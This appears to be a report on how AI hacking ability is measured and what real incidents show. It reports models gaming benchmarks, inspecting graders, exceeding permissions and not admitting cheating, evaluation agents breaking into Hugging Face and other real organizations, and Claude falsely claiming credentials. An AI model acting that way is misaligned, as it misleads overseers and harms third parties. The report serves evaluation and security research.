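Scores can also be too high when a model gets credit without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system in which an AI agent looks for weaknesses in a benchmark and then tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, in areas such as programming and web browsing. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

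The researchers then had another agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs blocked almost all the original tricks, but BenchJack found new ones. Only four benchmarks became substantially harder to cheat on after one round of repairs. On those four, the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10% within three rounds, and to zero on two. Most of the others had weaknesses in their basic design, such as too little separation between the model and the grader.

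BenchJack was meant to cheat, so the audit shows that high scores were possible without any skill, not that models earned their published scores by cheating. None of the ten benchmarks tests hacking, so the best evidence about cheating on cybersecurity tests comes from records of what models did.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, searched the records of its past evaluations and found that models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks. On Cybench, NIST reports three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution posted online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Cheating on three of Cybench's 40 tasks would add at most 7.5 percentage points to the score from a single run, which is enough to change a close ranking but not to make a weak model look strong.

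Attempts at cheating are more common than these numbers indicate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts actions outside a task's permitted scope, and a model can break the rules and still fail, so the rate doesn't mean that 14.1% of the model's score was false.

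Cheating could also distort comparisons between models. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible, so that a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often. If this holds for hacking tests, a faulty grader would exaggerate the lead of the best models.

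Careful benchmark design can stop much cheating from raising scores. Lee and Brumley's audit of 615 ExploitBench runs found 21 serious violations, in which a model tried to inspect the grader or go beyond its permissions, but none earned any credit. Nine models with three runs on each of 41 flaws should give 1,107 main runs, so the audit seems to cover only slightly more than half. In ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the benchmark's creators write that two fixes stopped agents from cheating and lowered their success rates, so scores from the older version are probably too high.

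ExploitGym has a related problem, in that models sometimes reach the flag through a flaw other than the one supplied. The judge rejected 206 of the 575 flags (36%) captured by the seven models, mostly for this reason. Counting every captured flag would have overstated how many of the supplied flaws the models could exploit.

### Epoch AI's combined index

With so many ways for one test to mislead, it makes sense to combine several. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the Cyber-ECI, is a modified version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

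score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Finding the values that best fit all the available scores makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

This method works well when the number of attempts differs between benchmarks. If every model gets 16 attempts on one benchmark and one on another, the first appears as an easier test. The method works less well when testers test models under different conditions on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI had to take many scores from developers' own documents or read them off published charts.

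Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI says the index "unambiguously" suggests a big jump for Mythos Preview. The evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend is good, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how big the jump was. The two models' intervals overlap slightly, but this makes the evidence for a gap between them look weaker than it is, because an error in the trend line would shift both models in the same direction.

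The index also depends on guesses about the maximum possible score on some benchmarks, including ExploitGym and CyberGym. The formula effectively compares models by their odds, the number of successes per failure on tasks that can be solved. The table shows how those odds change with the assumed maximum.

| Benchmark and assumed ceiling | Mythos Preview's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
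| ExploitGym, 100% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym, 65% (Epoch AI's choice) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| CyberGym, 95% (Epoch AI's choice) | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| CyberGym, 85% (hypothetical) | 44 | 26 | 1.7 |

The ceiling hardly matters for ExploitGym, where both models score far below it. Epoch AI likewise found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. But on CyberGym, a lower ceiling makes a gap of 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, look like a large difference in ability. Epoch AI suspects that its 95% ceiling is too high, but it doesn't report how a lower one would change the index.

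Anthropic's smart-contract test is another weak point. It is one of four tests that Epoch AI credits with much of Mythos Preview's lead. The test contains 405 contracts, and Epoch AI entered a score of 100% for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had written that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. If Anthropic meant the 12 contracts in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the 100% covers far fewer tasks than the other models' scores. A perfect result on 12 tasks is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

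### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger April version were two checkpoints, or copies of a model that its developer saves during training. Both had the same name, which contributed to the dispute over whether GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview.

In AISI's first comparison, the two companies' models seemed equal. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported the same conclusion in its headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Chance alone could produce this 2.8-point gap, even if all 95 tasks in AISI's suite had been expert-level.

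At the time of AISI's first comparison, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI later tested the April version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model was still at zero. People could therefore cite AISI's results both for and against the claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview.

Similar confusion can arise with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the name "GPT-5.6" alone doesn't identify which one was tested. OpenAI also warns in the preview card that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. The ExploitGym paper gives dated checkpoints for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but not for Mythos Preview.

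### What a score should come with

Testers could prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing a few details with every score:

- the exact checkpoint and whether the developer's safety filters were on
- the number of attempts per task and how the testers combined them
- the limit on time, tokens, turns or money, and how many runs reached it
- the scaffold, instructions and effort setting
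- the information the model received about each flaw, and which defenses were on
- how the grader recognized success and what the testers did to detect cheating
- the number of refusals and early stops
- the number of tasks, the margin of error and the estimated maximum score
- who ran the test

Publishing the full records of each run would help even more. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark whose public records let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole after somebody discovered it. If a test has to stay secret, its owners can publish the records for a representative sample of tasks. The margin of error matters too, but testers can keep it small without running the same number of attempts on every task. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

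Most of these details fit into a sentence or two, as in this description of the ExploitGym result at the start of this section: "The 23 April 2026 checkpoint of GPT-5.5, running in Codex at its 'xhigh' effort setting with OpenAI's filters off, exploited the intended flaw in 120 of 898 cases. For each case, it received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had one two-hour attempt with the software's defenses off."

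## Tests on simulated networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine. The data they want is often on another machine, which they can't access without other accounts. ExploitGym and ExploitBench end at the first break-in, so they don't test whether a model could go on to reach that data. Testers measure this on *cyber ranges*, which AISI defines as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems.

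Suppose an employee opens a malicious photo that lets an attacker take over their computer. The attacker still has to find out what else is on the network, get a password, use it to log in to a second machine, and repeat these steps until they reach the company's database. Security specialists call this *lateral movement*. A model doing it has to choose between many routes, keep track of what it found hours earlier, and recognize when a route leads nowhere.

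Noticing mistakes matters a great deal in a long attack. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 32-step attack in about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). If it can recognize a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its completion rate to about 72%. Recovering from mistakes also helps in tests with a single flaw, but those seldom involve so many steps.

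### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, with the goal of stealing data from a protected internal database. The network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the skills involved, including stealing login details and working out how unfamiliar programs operate, and describes a simple scaffold with standard hacking tools.

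Cooling Tower's target is the kind of control system that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), but has proved harder. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the range, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

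The table shows how many runs completed each range from start to finish. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table also gives exact 95% intervals for The Last Ones, calculated from the number of runs.

| Model | The Last Ones | 95% interval | Cooling Tower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | not completed |
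| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | not completed |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | not given |

AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, at the end of April, gave the model's result as 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is the only model in the table that anyone can download. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports Kimi K3's single success, which came just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole range on average.

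### What ten runs can show

Completions rose from three to six, but ten runs of each version are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview improved. If the two versions were equally good and completed the range nine times between them, chance would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

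Forty runs need not be very expensive. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, according to AISI. Mythos Preview costs five times as much to use, so 40 similar runs with it would cost about $17,000, not counting staff time.

AISI also reports how far each model got on average, counting failed runs. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. These averages separate the models better than completion counts do, but the steps vary in difficulty. The best open model in an earlier comparison, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long task.

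Runs on The Last Ones, however many there are, show only how well a model attacks that one network. The April version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a different range, which is better evidence of general skill than a few more successes on The Last Ones would have been.

### What the first two ranges leave out

Both ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test whether a model can break in, for example with a malicious photo or a stolen password.

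AISI writes that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. A model can therefore try hundreds of passwords or scan every machine on the network, limited only by its token budget. On a monitored network, the same behavior might get it locked out within minutes. A noisy model may even score higher than a careful one, since caution uses up tokens without raising the score.

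Builders of these ranges also place vulnerabilities in a sequence that leads to the goal, whereas an attacker on a real network may find no such path. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access to them. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

But the tests are also harder than real attacks in some ways. A run ends after 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. In a real attack, a human accomplice could also help a model that got stuck. Both are reasons to think the completion rates understate what a well-funded attacker could do on the same networks, though neither offsets the lack of defenders.

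### Zero Energy: a range with defenses

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time response. The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its network as divided into corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and protective software on the machines. The goal was to obtain the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password, and AISI did not plant a route to it.

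AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve it in any run.

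With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 74% to 100%, and with 11 in 11 it is 72% to 100%. So both models are reliable on this network, but the results don't show which is more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because every finished run succeeded, these figures omit no spending on failures, unlike the price of a successful ExploitBench run.

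The models had only the objective and no hints. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. No model had done this on AISI's earlier ranges. Such behavior partly answers the objection that a model on a range only follows a path set by the range's builders.

Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or shut the attacker out. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows security features that didn't work properly in the simulation, including one that protects stored login details. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

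A mistake in the range's router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first taking over the machines exposed to the outside. They still had no login details, but they started much closer to the goal than AISI had intended. AISI plans to fix this and to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

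The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the range as AISI built it, since better scaffolds or human help could only improve the models' results. But a model starting outside a correctly configured router, as AISI intended, might succeed less often, so the results may not be a floor for the intended range. The misconfiguration matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

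The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, interprets the result similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help. That seems a reasonable inference for companies with poor security and nobody watching for intruders, but the range provides little evidence either way about companies with a good security team.

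### The cyber time horizon

AISI also tries to express progress as a single number, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The estimate doesn't come from the ranges, because there were only two of them. It comes from a collection of smaller tasks, each of which tests a skill such as attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then ran the models on all the tasks and looked at how their success rates fell as the tasks got longer. A common way to model this is with the curve:

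success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*. A model that completes half of four-hour tasks would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks. This is one reason horizons from different studies can look inconsistent when they aren't.

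To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits a second curve through the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which raises yearly growth from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends.

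Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI used data from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI autonomy, to calculate that the horizon for software engineering has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. The studies use similar methods, so they could share the same errors.

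The method stops working once models succeed at almost every task. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

If two models both had *b* equal to 1 and 80% horizons of 25 and 250 hours, they would succeed on a 12-hour task 89% and 99% of the time, respectively. With one attempt at each of six such tasks, the weaker model would succeed at all six about half the time. Repeated attempts would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but only for those six tasks. To measure the horizon, AISI needs tasks that the models sometimes fail.

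The token limit makes the models fail more often, which keeps the results measurable for somewhat longer, but it also means that the horizon understates what they can do with a larger budget. A run on The Last Ones can use 40 times as many tokens. Mythos Preview completed a 20-hour range in six of ten attempts. This doesn't establish that its 50% horizon is above 20 hours, because one network can't represent all 20-hour tasks and the 20 hours is itself an estimate.

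### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

The AI security company Irregular tests long attacks with CyScenarioBench, which measures how well a model plans, adapts and recovers when something goes wrong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The smaller difference on CyScenarioBench is probably the better guide to how much the models differ in general, since a single range can go from impossible to easy once a model gets past one obstacle.

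Irregular keeps its tasks private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but readers can't judge how hard the scenarios are or whether the grading is sound. Irregular tests evasion of security measures in separate tasks, so the 59% may not reflect whether the model can stay hidden. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. This finding will be easier to check once a patch is out.

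OpenAI also runs private ranges. It reported GPT-5.5's results on them as pass@16, which counts a range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. That measure would hide most of the differences AISI found between models on The Last Ones.

These private tests feed into important decisions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra with public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert tests, but outsiders could examine only the public benchmarks. Zero Energy later provided evidence from outside the company on the second condition. That evidence is fairly good for working from a goal alone, but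 the target was only partly hardened, since some of its Windows protections were off and nobody was answering the alarms.

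## Evidence from real attacks

An attacker on a real network has to find a way in and gain something from the attack, possibly while someone is watching for intruders. Successful attacks on real networks are the best evidence for the last of the five steps, using exploits against many real systems. These successes are harder to check than benchmark scores because the victim or the AI developer usually holds the records.

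### What a mass attack needs besides an exploit

Suppose an attacker wants to use a working exploit for the photo viewer on thousands of people. The exploit may depend on where one version of the viewer keeps its data, and fail on other versions. A mass attack has to work across all the versions and settings the victims have, and each failure may crash the viewer and leave a record.

The attacker also needs targets who haven't installed the fix, and has to get the photo past their email filters and persuade them to open it. Server flaws suit mass attacks better, because nobody has to open anything. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes an August 2026 case involving PaperCut, a print-server program. Two flaws in it together let outsiders run commands without logging in. Four days after the flaws became public, a campaign began that hit hundreds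 of organizations, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic. The attacker probably used AI tools to build and test the exploits and to draw up the list of targets. Within minutes of first getting in, the attacker reached a domain administrator's account, which controls a whole Windows network.

A campaign on that scale is hard to hide. Once one victim spots the attack, security companies can tell everyone else what to look for and which addresses to block. Google's researchers say automated attack tools "currently trade stealth for velocity", though they expect the tools to become stealthier.

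Then the attacker has to profit. A ransomware gang needs to negotiate, collect payments and launder the money. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that this administrative work holds back many criminal businesses more than programming does. A spy needs to stay in the network long enough to find the right files, but doesn't need to collect money from the victim.

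Forecasts of huge AI attacks often leave out these requirements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents could create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". Martin objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. That doesn't prove such a botnet impossible, but Amodei would have to explain all three to support his forecast, and better exploits would address only the first.

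### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers have been observed using only a small share of known vulnerabilities. The US agency CISA keeps the best-known catalogue of exploited flaws. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (jericho, 2026) compared the catalogue's size in April 2026 with three others. The last column divides each count by 230,000, about the number of CVEs in 2025. That number has since grown, so the true shares are somewhat lower.

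| Catalogue | Exploited flaws | Share of 230,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CISA | 1,559 | 0.7% |
| EU vulnerability database | 1,572 | 0.7% |
| VulnCheck | 4,757 | 2.1% |
| VulnDB | 7,014 | 3.0% |

The other standard guide is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each CVE's chance of being exploited in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that runs EPSS, says 2% to 7% of published flaws are ever seen exploited. *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, from the security-training company KnowBe4, quotes two other figures, 4% from CISA and less than 1% from a website called the Zero Day Clock.

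The catalogues differ by a factor of more than four mainly because exploitation is hard to see and tedious to record. CISA includes a flaw only if it has a CVE and there is something users can do about it. jericho, who works on VulnDB, says more than 800 of its exploited flaws have no CVE. Many intrusion detectors flag a general type of attack rather than the specific flaw the attacker used. Researchers also miss reports in other languages, especially Chinese. VulnDB's count rose from 4,123 to 7,014 in a little over 15 months, and jericho attributes much of the rise to staff cataloguing old attacks.

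Even a perfect catalogue would miss attacks that no victim noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit recently published flaws. Catalogues can also overcount. A brief audit by jericho found dozens of flaws on VulnCheck's list that didn't belong there. But the undercount is almost certainly larger than the overcount, so these shares are best read as minimums.

The risk can be high even when the share is low, because each flaw counts once in a catalogue no matter how often attackers use it. The PaperCut campaign reached hundreds of organizations with two flaws. Attackers also concentrate on software that many people run. Microsoft's products alone account for 778 of VulnDB's exploited flaws, about 11%.

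### An espionage campaign that only Anthropic could see

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organizations. The group broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

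Security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this, because Anthropic's report named no victims and gave none of the usual *indicators of compromise*. These are traces an attack leaves behind, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other companies use to search their own records for the same intruder. Critics had been able to show what was wrong with the withdrawn ransomware paper because it cited public sources, but Anthropic's report gave them no comparable evidence to examine.

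Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims' names, though that doesn't explain the missing indicators. Only Anthropic could see the instructions the attackers gave Claude and the model's replies, so its account of how the group used the model is worth taking seriously. The 80% to 90% figure is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how Anthropic divided the attack into tasks, and an AI that makes a thousand routine requests may do most of the work without doing the hard part.

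The report wasn't evidence of new exploit skills either. According to Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic described the AI as running widely available open-source tools at greater scale, not inventing new methods. They also cite a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. If Anthropic's account is right, the 2025 campaign showed that a model could combine existing tools to attack real targets, with people choosing the targets and approving the main steps.

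### A crime group's zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google published a case involving skills closer to those tested by the exploit benchmarks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals were planning a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw let them skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

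Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its evidence is the style of the code. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations, had neat help menus and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they are weak evidence of who found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

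Google also argues that language models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rest of the code. Fuzzers would miss it because they look for crashes, but a model can infer from the code what the developer meant to do. A human reviewer can do this too, and people found such logic bugs long before language models existed.

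The maker's patch confirms that the flaw was real. Google didn't name the tool or the criminals, so outsiders couldn't connect the patch to the case or examine the script. Nobody outside Google has confirmed that AI was involved, and Google sells security services and AI models. It said it doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

The case is also weak evidence about mass attacks. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed a supply of stolen logins. Google says only that its intervention "may have" prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered them. They seem to have had a real vulnerability and a plan to exploit it, but no victim is known.

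### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

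On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, each published a report. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This is much stronger evidence than the espionage report because the victim announced the break-in before anyone had publicly connected it with an AI developer, and OpenAI then accepted responsibility for something embarrassing. METR and Redwood presumably relied on OpenAI for the agents' records, but they were free to disagree with its interpretation. So there is little doubt that AI agents broke into a real company with its normal defenses in place.

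It is less clear how often the agents would succeed elsewhere. Hugging Face is one company, and 700 agents working together had far more computing power than the single runs in most benchmarks. The agents also did not need to make money, and the company found and announced the attack within five days of its start.

A second case suggests that this wasn't a fluke. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. A harmful software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. These cases show that current models can get into some real networks, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate because the targets weren't chosen as a sample.

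### What criminals told each other

If AI had made hacking much easier for ordinary criminals, they would probably have talked about it. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh and two colleagues looked for such talk in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (programming by describing what you want to a chatbot). Removing discussions from before ChatGPT's release left 97,895 threads, dated from November 2022 to 10 December 2025.

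A program sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read a sample of 3,203. The sample included random threads, threads from each topic, and threads that a language model had flagged as about vibe coding. The model flagged only 2,603 threads, or 2.7% of the total, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. They saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. Beginners got little from chatbots because they didn't know what to ask for or how to fix the code they got back, and ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine work. The main users were people running spam websites, romance scams and other schemes that were already heavily automated. Products advertised as criminal chatbots mostly disappointed their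 buyers. AI companies' safety restrictions seemed to work, since by late 2024 a way around them usually lasted only days.

A smaller study had similar findings. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, in which criminals used chatbots to draft phishing emails, write snippets of code and prepare for scam calls.

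Silence on a forum is imperfect evidence, because someone with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums like to boast, and that criminals did discuss the uses that worked, such as automated spam. That is a fair point about low-level criminals, but the study leaves out organized crime groups and governments, the attackers most likely to develop their own exploits.

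Its end date matters even more, because the last threads are from December 2025, when the best models could seldom write a browser exploit. When Collier presented the findings at a London conference, Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, responded by citing the institute's simulated 32-step attack, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. "It was a system that hacked," he said. But Collier had measured what criminals were doing with older models, while Beaumont was describing what a newer model could do on a network without defenders.

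### The calm of May and the cases since

A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, many professional network defenders thought that governments had overreacted. Vicens, a Reuters reporter, interviewed several of them for an article published on 20 May. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said nobody knew how its abilities would carry over to real attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security company Halcyon, pointed out that criminals were already very good without AI, and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour.

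No wave of attacks had followed the launch, as they said, but few organizations had access to the model, so a month without one showed very little about what attackers would do with it. One early user also told Vicens that the model found more flaws than its predecessors and needed less careful instructions, which makes it easier for less skilled users to find flaws.

Since then, the evidence has changed considerably. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and the PaperCut campaign, three reports from the autumn describe attackers who handed much of the work to AI:

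- In September, Google reported that attackers had used AI agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details in bulk. It took them less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.
- An AI agent used two zero-days in Zammad, a help-desk program, to break into DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteers who report vulnerabilities. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, writes that the agent gained full control within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services.
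- In November, Google described an unprotected server that held a system called exploit_agent. It was built to compare software before and after a security patch, work out what the patch fixed, write an exploit and launch it. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

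The DIVD break-in is the most worrying of the three because it combined zero-days, a real victim and movement through the network. But its speed suggests the exploit was ready before the attack began, so the break-in doesn't show whether the agent or a person found the flaws.

The evidence in the exploit_agent case is unusually good. Google's investigators found the software itself, along with data about victims and scripts for later stages of an attack. Google calls it the first attack it has observed in which AI handled both discovery and exploitation without a person. The word "discovery" somewhat overstates what the system did, because the patches showed it where to look. Readers would need both the number of sites the system attacked and the number it broke into to judge how well it performed.

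These cases show that the forum study's description of AI as a helper with routine code is out of date for at least some attackers, but not that such attacks are common. Much AI-written attack code still doesn't work. After PHP, a programming language used by many websites, received security patches on 21 October, people published hundreds of supposed exploits that were broken and probably AI-made, according to TechRadar. Attackers couldn't use them, but defenders had to spend time checking them.

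### The Zero Day Clock

Many warnings about AI and hacking rely on *time to exploit*, the time from when a flaw becomes public to when attackers first use it. The best-known source is the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig. The site draws on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* repeated the Clock's projection that it would soon be one minute.

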